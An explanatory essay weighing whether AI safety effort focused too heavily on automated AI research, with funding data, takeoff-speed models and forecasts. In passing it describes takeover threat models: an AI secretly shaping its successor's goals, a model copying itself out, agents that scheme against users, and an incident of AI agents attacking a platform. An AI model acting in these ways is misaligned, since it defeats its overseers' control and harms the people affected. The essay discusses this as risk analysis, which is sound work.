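# Was It Right to Concentrate AI Safety Effort on Automated AI Research?

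## The crowding-out charge and what a sound allocation means

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about where the worst harm will come from. Some worry most about AI systems that escape human control, others about people who use AI as a weapon, and others about what AI will do to jobs, governments and the balance of power. Between 2024 and 2026, much of the field began planning around one way humans could lose control, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Critics charge that this focus took money, people and attention away from the other dangers.

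The dispute is about how to divide limited money and time. Funders and researchers have to choose which pathways to harm to work on without knowing how fast AI will improve once it does its own research. If it improves very fast, years of work on harms other than loss of control may count for little. If it improves slowly, people will live for a decade or more with capable systems that criminals can misuse and institutions can mishandle, and a field that prepared for a sudden loss of control will have done little to help them.

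### The terms

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. For example, to test whether a new mix of training data improves a model's mathematics, a system might write the code, launch the training runs, read the results and pick the next experiment. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that it had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

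Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that far surpasses human experts. If AI systems took over the research at a leading laboratory in January 2028 and far surpassed every human expert by the middle of 2029, takeoff would have lasted eighteen months. A takeoff is fast if it takes months to about two years, and slow if it takes many years.

Takeover risk is the risk that misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers did not intend, gain control from humans. An AI system doing research inside a laboratory might tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shares its goals and hides them. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do serious harm, as when a hostile biologist gets a model's help in making a pathogen more contagious. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes institutions, power and incentives,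 without any single malicious user or rogue system. *Risk Areas*, a summary page for a report on AI safety and security, likewise distinguishes structural risk by the absence of a single agent at fault. For example, if every firm in an industry replaces its staff with AI because its competitors do, workers lose their bargaining power even though no firm intended that.

The line between misuse and misalignment is blurry. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) observed that almost everyone separates the two, and then proposed dropping the distinction. One practical reason to be cautious about the distinction is that the same work can address both risks. For example, good computer security at a laboratory stops a thief from stealing a model and also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out.

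### Arrival and speed are different questions

Timelines are beliefs about when a given level of AI capability will arrive. They don't by themselves imply anything about how long takeoff lasts. Two invented scenarios illustrate the difference. Both start in 2028, with AI systems doing nearly all the research at one laboratory.

In one scenario, each generation of AI finds better training methods, which make the next generation a better researcher, and by early 2030 the laboratory has systems far beyond any human expert. In the other, AI systems write code and design experiments quickly, but the experiments still need scarce chips and weeks of running time, and the easy improvements run out. Progress is faster than it was in 2027, yet in 2040 human experts still match AI in many fields. Someone who forecast "automated AI research by 2028" would have been right in both scenarios, but a funder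 could not have known from that forecast alone whether to prepare for two years of upheaval or twelve years of strong, widely available AI.

Anthropic's essay sketches three possible futures: capabilities level off, efficiency gains continue but expose bottlenecks elsewhere in development, or AI systems reach full recursive self-improvement. The second would combine early arrival with a slower takeoff.

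A gradual takeoff need not be slow either. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), expected automation's role in AI development to grow gradually, with no single moment of breakthrough. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed that there would be no sudden jump, but answered that an exponential curve is continuous and can still be very steep.

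### How automated research became the focus

The idea is much older than the technology. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who made it a central concern of alignment research in the 2000s and 2010s. (Alignment is the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.)

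Coding agents, AI programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision, provided some evidence for the old argument. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. Before then, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its codebase. By June 2026 the share had passed 80%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*. This is Anthropic's count of its own code, and writing code is only part of research. Still, planners in 2026 could watch laboratories hand parts of research over to AI one after another, whereas in 2023 they had mostly theory to go on.

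### The charge at full strength

Several serious dangers don't depend on self-improving AI. The plainest example, from Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, is a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon and needs a model with strong biological capabilities, even if it is mediocre at everything else. Solving alignment would not remove the danger either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) warns that humans could still cause a catastrophe with obedient systems, by building AI-enabled weapons or deploying AI recklessly. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that misuse can arrive quickly even where AI changes the economy slowly, because attackers don't have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, as firms do before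 they gain much from it.

Critics inside and outside the field say safety work has focused too much on some problems and neglected others. Benjamin Todd, who works within the field, held more than 25 conversations in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers who work on catastrophic risks. He reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that the community was plausibly "somewhat too focused" on misalignment relative to misuse or concentration of power. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing from outside the field, complained that safety research dwells on harmful capabilities and neglects what happens downstream of them. They found a striking lack of knowledge about how attackers use AI.

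In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp suggest that the lean might persist because long causal chains are harder to model than short ones and so get less weight than they deserve. It is easy to model a misaligned AI taking over, for example, but hard to model rights violations weakening a democracy so that it fails to coordinate against later threats. They concede that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

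The law professor Peter Salib came closest to making the crowding-out charge in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He warned that a "myopic focus on insignificant paths to danger" could lead people to overlook the most significant ones, and he urged regulators to redouble their work on other risks if self-improvement proved less likely than most accounts assume. In a shorter version for the Alignment Forum, he explained that because safety resources are scarce, people should allocate them by each risk's expected cost. He named bioterrorism as one area to move them to, but added that total investment in safety was much too small.

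Salib's reason for doubting self-improvement has held up less well than his rule. He argued that a capable AI would decline to build a stronger successor because it could not be sure of the successor's goals. It would fear the successor for the same reasons that humans fear a stronger AI. His argument concerns what AI systems would choose to do, but the laboratories have since assigned them the work.

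The other critics had somewhat different targets. Todd wrote about misalignment in general, while Müller and Spielkamp wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with general cognitive abilities like a human's) and about ethical theories that give great weight to the far future. Applying any of their criticisms to the focus on automated research in particular requires a further argument.

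### Three claims in one

Crowding out means effort on one risk reduces the effort another would otherwise have received. The charge therefore contains three claims, each of which could be false even if the other two were true.

The opening claim is that other risks lost resources, which has to mean that they received less than they would have otherwise. A smaller share of a growing total can still be more money. Todd found that the number of people in AI safety was rising partly through organisations reassigning staff and partly through newcomers. Reassigning an analyst leaves other work undone, but a newcomer who joined the field because of automated research may have taken nothing from biosecurity.

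The next claim is that these risks lost out because of the focus on automated research. The critics themselves have supplied some of the best evidence for a rival explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm. They blame the lack of investment on the American state, which they say has too many veto points, too much procedure and too many agencies that would have to cooperate. If they are right, defences against misuse would have received too little investment even if nobody had worried about self-improving AI. Todd mentions another possible cause, that donors had less money than before.

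The last claim is that the loss was a mistake. Proving that the loss happened and what caused it doesn't settle this, because every choice under a fixed budget takes resources from something else. The answer depends on what the money and people achieved where they went, compared with what they would have achieved elsewhere.

### The defenders' answer

Defenders of the focus say that most other developments in AI depend on automated research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that present calculations about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. If that is right, a defence against today's phishing emails or chatbots protects people only briefly, while the character of the systems that emerge from the loop matters for everything afterwards. The work also has to come early, because nobody can count on being able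 to pause halfway through a fast takeoff to invent methods of oversight.

They add that research done by AI differs in kind from research that humans do with better tools. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research would produce too much information too quickly for people to check, and that each improvement in AI would speed up further research. He thinks the proposed remedies, such as monitors that read a model's written reasoning, are fragile.

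People on this side of the argument also hold that uncertainty doesn't excuse delay. The AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when some observers extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and others replied that predictions of a global pandemic still rested on unproven assumptions. It says the right course was to act on the best guess available. The example supports acting under uncertainty, but it cannot show that a fast takeoff is the best guess about AI, and the group itself cites the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as a false alarm.

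The two sides' arguments are more compatible than their tone suggests. Both can accept that a fast takeoff is possible without thinking it probable. Defenders think it is likely enough to justify the focus, given how much early work would matter if it happened, while critics think the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

### The standard of judgement

The natural test for such a dispute is each option's expected value, which is the good it would do in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability, summed over all scenarios. The numbers in this table are invented only to show the method.

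| Use of $10 million | Good done if takeoff is fast (30% likely) | Good done if takeoff is slow (70% likely) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Misuse risk | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |

On these figures the money should go to takeover risk. That decision is sound even though misuse will turn out to have been the better choice seven times in ten. If the probability of a fast takeoff falls below about 27%, the money should go to misuse instead.

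Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy. They argue that there is no record of similar past events or precise model from which to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, and that forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. They think policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view proves right. Their objection is strongest when a government restricts people's freedom based on a contested estimate, and weaker when a funder divides a research budget, which the same essay calls an area where compromise is healthy. Even a funder who splits the money equally is implicitly weighting the scenarios. But the objection does show that an allocation deserves suspicion if it is right only within a narrow range of probabilities.

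Advice should be judged by the evidence available at the time. In July 2025 the Washington think tank Brookings published *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, which advised researchers and policymakers to spend most of their energy on more urgent risks. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. Anthropic's figure of 80% came eleven months later, so it cannot count against that advice. But "not a shred" was too strong even then. That same summer, the AI Futures Project pointed to press reports of Anthropic using its own models in its work and to a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that perhaps nothing about advanced AI was as significant as its use for faster AI research. It is harder to say whether such early signs should have redirected much funding,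 and the events of 2026 do not settle that question.

The standard applies to the field as a whole, because the value of one more person on a problem depends on how many already work on it. Individuals in a well-balanced field can therefore rightly make different choices. A large funder can shift the balance by itself, but its staff time is limited. A commenter on Todd's post noted that making small grants in an unfamiliar area can keep such a funder from making larger ones elsewhere. A medium-sized donor who specialises can make the small grants instead.

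Employees of AI laboratories have access to unreleased models that outsiders lack, which gives them a reason to work on overseeing automated research even if the field as a whole does too much of this work. Clune goes further in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He reasons that humanity will build self-improving AI anyway and that he can do the most good by making it safer, and he says he respects those who decline to work on it.

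A government is responsible to all its citizens whatever happens, so it cannot specialise as a donor can. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that governments focus on optionality, the capacity to respond well across a broad range of scenarios.

Four years of training are of little use to a student preparing for an event two years away, and Todd remarked that most people can do little about transformative AI that arrives within three years. Lists of priorities offer students only limited help. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, places loss of control and engineered pandemics among its core problems and catastrophic AI misuse among its emerging priorities, so a young biologist worried about AI-designed pathogens could find her subject under either heading. She may reasonably choose her work based on her aptitude for biology, even if she thinks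 a fast takeoff is more likely than not.

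## Finding out how much effort went where

The claim that the focus on automated AI research crowded out other safety work is hard to test, because nobody can observe how much funding would have gone to work on misuse or structural risk without that focus. Slower growth in that funding would count as a loss, as would an outright fall.

Suppose a foundation spent $100 million in 2024, including $20 million on misuse. By 2026 its staff have become worried about automated AI research, and it spends $300 million, including $45 million on misuse. Misuse has dropped from 20% of the budget to 15%, but spending on it has more than doubled. Whether the worry reduced spending on misuse depends on how much the foundation would have spent on it otherwise.

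| What the foundation would have done without the worry | Misuse funding in that case | Effect of the worry on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its budget at $100 million, split as before | $20 million | Gain of $25 million |
| Grown to $225 million, split as before | $45 million | None |
| Grown to $300 million, split as before | $60 million | Loss of $15 million |

The share falls from 20% to 15% whichever row is true, so the fall by itself is not evidence of crowding out. If the budget would otherwise have stayed at $100 million, worry about automated research brought in new money, and some of it went to work on misuse.

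A researcher could estimate the missing figure from how fast misuse funding grew before the focus took hold, or from funders that never adopted it. Records of particular decisions would be better evidence. They might show that a foundation turned down a biosecurity proposal to save money for alignment, or that a think tank moved an analyst from cyber defence to automated AI research. But funders seldom publish the proposals they turn down.

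### The largest funder

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grants platform keeps up to date, lists what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Its entries add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though Manifund warns that many are guesses and that some money appears twice. With that much growth, work on a particular risk could lose two thirds of its share of the funding and still receive as much money as before.

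About 70% of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The funder published its own figures in September 2026, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). (Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for a field.)

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Biosecurity as a share of the two |
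|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | Over $150 million by early September | Not yet comparable |

Both budgets slightly more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and biosecurity grew a little faster. The 2026 figures cover different periods, so biosecurity's share could still rise or fall. If Coefficient made no more biosecurity grants after early September, biosecurity would end the year with about 13% of the combined budgets and more than twice the money it had in 2025. If Coefficient kept making biosecurity grants at the pace of the first eight months, the share would be about 18%.

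These numbers count against the simple charge that money for AI safety came out of the budget for preventing pandemics. It could still be true that biosecurity funding would have tripled in 2025 if alignment had not been competing with it. But Coefficient's account of its growth makes a fixed total budget look unlikely. It is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare, and it says it is expanding partly because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready for them.

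Staff time may be scarcer than money, however. Coefficient names it as its main constraint. A grantmaker who spends a month on an alignment institute cannot spend that month on a vaccine project, even if the foundation could afford both. By Manifund's count, 43 of the 119 Coefficient staff who work on grants are on AI teams. Without a comparable count for 2023, nobody can say how many of those 43 would otherwise have worked on something else.

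Biosecurity spending is also only a rough measure of spending to prevent AI misuse. Better masks and air filters protect people from natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones, so some of this money would be worth spending even if AI didn't exist. Coefficient's post gives no separate figures for AI-enabled cyberattacks, concentration of power or harm to institutions, so at the largest funder we can test for crowding out in only one kind of misuse work and can't test for it in work on structural risks.

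The figures in the table are commitments, which can cover several years. Coefficient's 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. The amount of work done in 2026 will therefore grow by less than the commitments do. Totals also depend on what is counted. Manifund puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million, not $351 million, because it adds up two of the funder's public grant lists, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. Comparisons between years need to use the same count throughout, so that a change in what is counted isn't mistaken for a change in priorities.

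### Smaller funders and money from outside the field

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, favoured AI more strongly. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants but does not divide them by cause. When recipients are sorted by their main work, about 86% of the money goes to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Nearly all the biosecurity money, $2.25 million, went to SecureBio and its sister project SecureDNA.

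The 86% does not measure concern about takeover, let alone about automated research. Applicants could flag their projects for a "freedom" track, a "fairness" track or both, and flagged projects received $15.4 million, or 45% of the total. Both tracks address structural risks. Shapira (2026), an evaluator for the following year's round, wrote in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the freedom track is meant to prevent concentrations of authority, and the fairness track to empower the disempowered and resist monopolies in AI.

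But the flags are also a loose guide. Evaluators on the freedom track recommended nearly all of the $1.6 million that went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for warning that AI will escape human control. The fund cautions that evaluators crossed track boundaries so often in 2025 that the distinctions became less meaningful.

One year's split cannot show a trend either. According to Manifund, the fund's annual total fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, then rose to $64 million in 2026. Crowding out is more plausible in a year when the total falls, because one cause can then get more only if another gets less. To test for it in 2025, someone would have to sort the 2024 grants the same way and compare the dollar amounts.

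Other funders have made misuse a priority. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 by Manifund's count. In June 2026 the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba published *Resilience in the age of AI*, which set out four areas for the programme he runs at the foundation: biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effect of AI on young people. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, and that the foundation now regards alignment as only one part of the problem. The programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Zaremba did not divide that sum among the four areas, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so most of the money could turn out to be for either misuse or alignment.

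The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic comes closest to specialising in misuse. The wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, lists Macroscopic's three concerns as catastrophic misuse by malevolent or fanatical people, conflict, and the welfare of AI systems, and puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. Macroscopic plans to provide up to $100 million in 2026 across all its focus areas, including animal welfare, according to its grants page as quoted by Manifund. A similar annual figure in a profile on the jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, includes investments as well as grants. Macroscopic doesn't publish how much of the total goes to work on misuse.

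Some of the largest sums come from organisations missing from the usual lists of AI safety funders. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026), a large American philanthropy, announced $100 million over five years for work that includes protecting power grids, water systems and hospitals from AI-enabled threats. In September the company OpenAI committed $1 billion to defending essential American services against cyberattacks (*OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in the whole year, but part of OpenAI's commitment will be AI tools, training and technical help, so it isn't directly comparable to $1 billion in grants.

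Known grants for structural risk are smaller. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with Macroscopic, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can keep some influence over AI.

Most of this money arrived in 2026. It weakens the claim that misuse is short of funds now, but a critic who made the same claim in early 2025 could have been right. It also doesn't show how the AI safety funders spent their own budgets. Hewlett's grants might have filled a gap that those funders left, or Hewlett might have made them anyway, as an extension of the cyber programme it has run for a decade.

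### No budget line for automated AI research

None of these funders reports automated AI research as a separate category. Coefficient has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that plans for transformative AI arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of arrival dates. But that team is defined by when transformative AI arrives, not by whether automated AI research speeds it up, and Coefficient has not published the team's budget.

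Individual grants are also hard to classify. Redwood is known for research on AI control, meaning methods for getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is misaligned. A laboratory could use those methods to supervise automated researchers, and a bank could use them on an AI that handles payments. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that concerned people worried about cyberattacks as much as people worried about takeover. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Better alignment would help in a slow takeoff as well as in a fast one driven by automated research.

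The grants to Redwood, Resolution and Epoch come to about $300 million. If they all fall within the 2026 total, counting all of them rather than none as spending on automated AI research raises its share of Coefficient's AI safety budget by nearly 30 percentage points. Any exact figure for that share therefore depends mostly on how the analyst defines automated AI research.

Misuse grants raise the same difficulty. The EA Forum's examples of Macroscopic's work against misuse are information security and compute governance, meaning rules about who may use large numbers of AI chips. Both would also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself or acquire computing power. Even a small set of grants can cover both misuse and misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a cohort of 11 projects that shared just over $5 million from the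 fund, which leading AI companies back. The projects included an AI-driven detector for biological threats and monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users.

A few grants are easier to classify. The largest grant that the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in 2025, at $2.04 million, went to the AI Futures Project, whose scenarios depend on AI systems taking over AI research. That was 6% of the round, and slightly less than SecureBio and SecureDNA together received. So this fund did not give far more to the work most visibly about automated research than to biosecurity. The published lists don't show whether the round's many alignment grants belong to the same pathway.

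Counts of people are scarcer than counts of money. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that technical safety research receives much more funding than policy work, but said he had not seriously tried to estimate the amounts. He also cited an estimate from LinkedIn profiles that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Both comparisons sort effort by type of work, so they could reveal a shortage of lobbyists but not of people working on misuse. Someone could adapt the LinkedIn method to trace where the people now working on automated AI research were employed in 2023, and count how many left biosecurity or cyber defence to do it.

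### What laboratories publish and what the public worries about

AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research, and most don't publish what it costs. Including their internal budgets could completely change estimates of how much effort went where. If a company assigns 50 engineers to supervise the AI systems that do its research, it adds to the effort on automated research, but those engineers don't appear in any list of grants. Neither do 50 engineers assigned to other safety work, such as blocking requests for help with weapons.

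Published papers offer a partial view of this work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss and co-authors, 2025) examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares the output of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with that of six American universities. It finds that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which come before a model's release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, waned. It also identifies research gaps in areas including medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive design.

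This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that safety research neglects what happens downstream of a model's capabilities, but it is weaker evidence about funding. A paper on alignment may use a hundred times as much computing power as a paper on bias, or a hundredth as much. Companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep some findings private, and may choose not to describe research on blocking bioweapon requests in detail. Testing before release can also help prevent misuse, as when evaluators check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. The papers end in March 2025, before most of the growth in grants and before AI systems wrote most of Anthropic's code.

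Another version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), which reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout the experiments.

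That is good evidence against one way crowding out might happen, at least over the length of a survey. It doesn't show whether years of such headlines would have the same effect, or whether politicians with room for one AI bill respond as survey participants do. The headlines were also about existential risk in general, not AI systems doing AI research. The bigger problem for funding is that people can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, but a programme officer who is equally worried about pandemics and takeover still has to divide one budget and one working week between them.

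## Estimating the chance of a fast takeoff, in 2025 and now

Nobody has seen AI systems take over AI research, so estimates of takeoff speed come from economic models fitted to the record of human researchers. By 2025 these models showed that a fast takeoff was a serious possibility, but they were too imprecise to show that it was likely.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

A feedback loop in which AI improves AI accelerates only if the capacity to do research grows faster than the work each improvement requires. That work increases with each improvement because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

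*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with a laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the discoveries in two papers halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next halving takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them, and progress has slowed. If it takes three papers, they need only six weeks, and progress has sped up even though research has become harder.

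Whether a takeoff is fast depends mainly on r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software means algorithms, training methods, data and everything else except chips. It counts as doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many AI researchers would.

For software to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the workforce. Therefore:

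time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, while doublings get longer if r is less than 1. Eth and Davidson work through an example of each case, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| Doubling of software | Time it takes if r = 0.7 | Time it takes if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
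| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| All five | 300 days | About 73 days |

Five doublings make software 32 times better. Eth and Davidson estimate that leading AI systems were already improving by very roughly that much each year, from software and hardware combined. So even with r at 0.7, the first year after automation would bring as much relative progress as a year does now, and it would start from systems that can already do all AI research. The acceleration at r = 3 could not last forever, because r must fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do.

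### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing the growth in human research effort with the improvement in software. Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a median of 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in related fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

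All this progress happened while computing power was growing, so it may be a poor guide to a loop that runs on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 for that reason. They were reluctant to give a probability for accelerating software progress, but put it at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stayed constant and no social factors intervened.

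In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started their estimate at 1.4 and doubled it because more efficient training also makes models more capable. They raised the result to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that come with new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen by 2030.

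Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. For instance, the initial doubling is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving the other adjustments unchanged gives a final figure of almost exactly 1. We therefore cannot tell from the available data which side of the threshold we are on, and Davidson and Houlden account for this by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

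Davidson and Houlden's simulations gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from the first ChatGPT. The simulations held computing power constant, which probably biases these estimates downward. They also left out any pause for people to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks, which biases the estimates upward. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

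### What could slow the loop

The most disputed limit on takeoff speed is the computing power available for experiments. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but their median estimate is that software would progress only 8 times as fast, because the copies would share the same chips for testing their ideas and would duplicate some of each other's work.

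*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. It also points to evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If that is right, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep discovering better algorithms and gain little from them.

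There is also evidence on the other side. AI researchers whom the AI Futures Project interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by only 40%. Eth and Davidson add that efficient software reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce chips as inconclusive.

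Training also takes time. If each generation of AI needed a two-month training run, there could be only six generations a year, however clever the researchers were. But laboratories could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. Eth and Davidson calculate that an unlimited series of runs would fit into 20 months if each run took 10% less time than the last, and into eight months if each took 25% less. They conclude that training time would probably delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

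A third difficulty is that AI may be good only at easy discoveries. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but may reach only the low-hanging fruit. The evaluation group METR tested something close to this in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because people had already found the easy gains, but an automated laboratory would soon be in the same position.

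The last factor slowing a takeoff is the work that AI cannot do yet. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's week and AI reduces that to nothing. The researcher then works about 1.7 times as fast, and further improvements in coding tools won't increase that. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where human review of Claude's code became the bottleneck.

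The same can happen within the technology. If training a model involves two equally expensive computations, and AI makes one of them almost free, training still costs about half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve the remaining part.

Tasks that AI cannot do mostly delay the start of takeoff. Once AI can do all of the research, people no longer slow it down, except where they choose to keep checking the work. Scarce chips and diminishing returns would still slow research, so they matter more for how long takeoff lasts.

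### Forecasts of arrival

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Other informed people put similar milestones decades later. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, collects several of these forecasts and stresses that most are wide distributions, so a single year describes them poorly.

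The table gives some of the best known. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil is a co-founder of Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
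| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals at every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

None of these milestones is the automation of AI research, the event that starts takeoff. That could happen years before the dates in the table, because AI systems could take over research at one laboratory while lawyers and accountants kept their jobs. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, has given a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

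A forecast can depend more on the milestone chosen than on who makes the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, shows this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The report adds that people with similar training and the same data still disagree widely even when they use the same definition.

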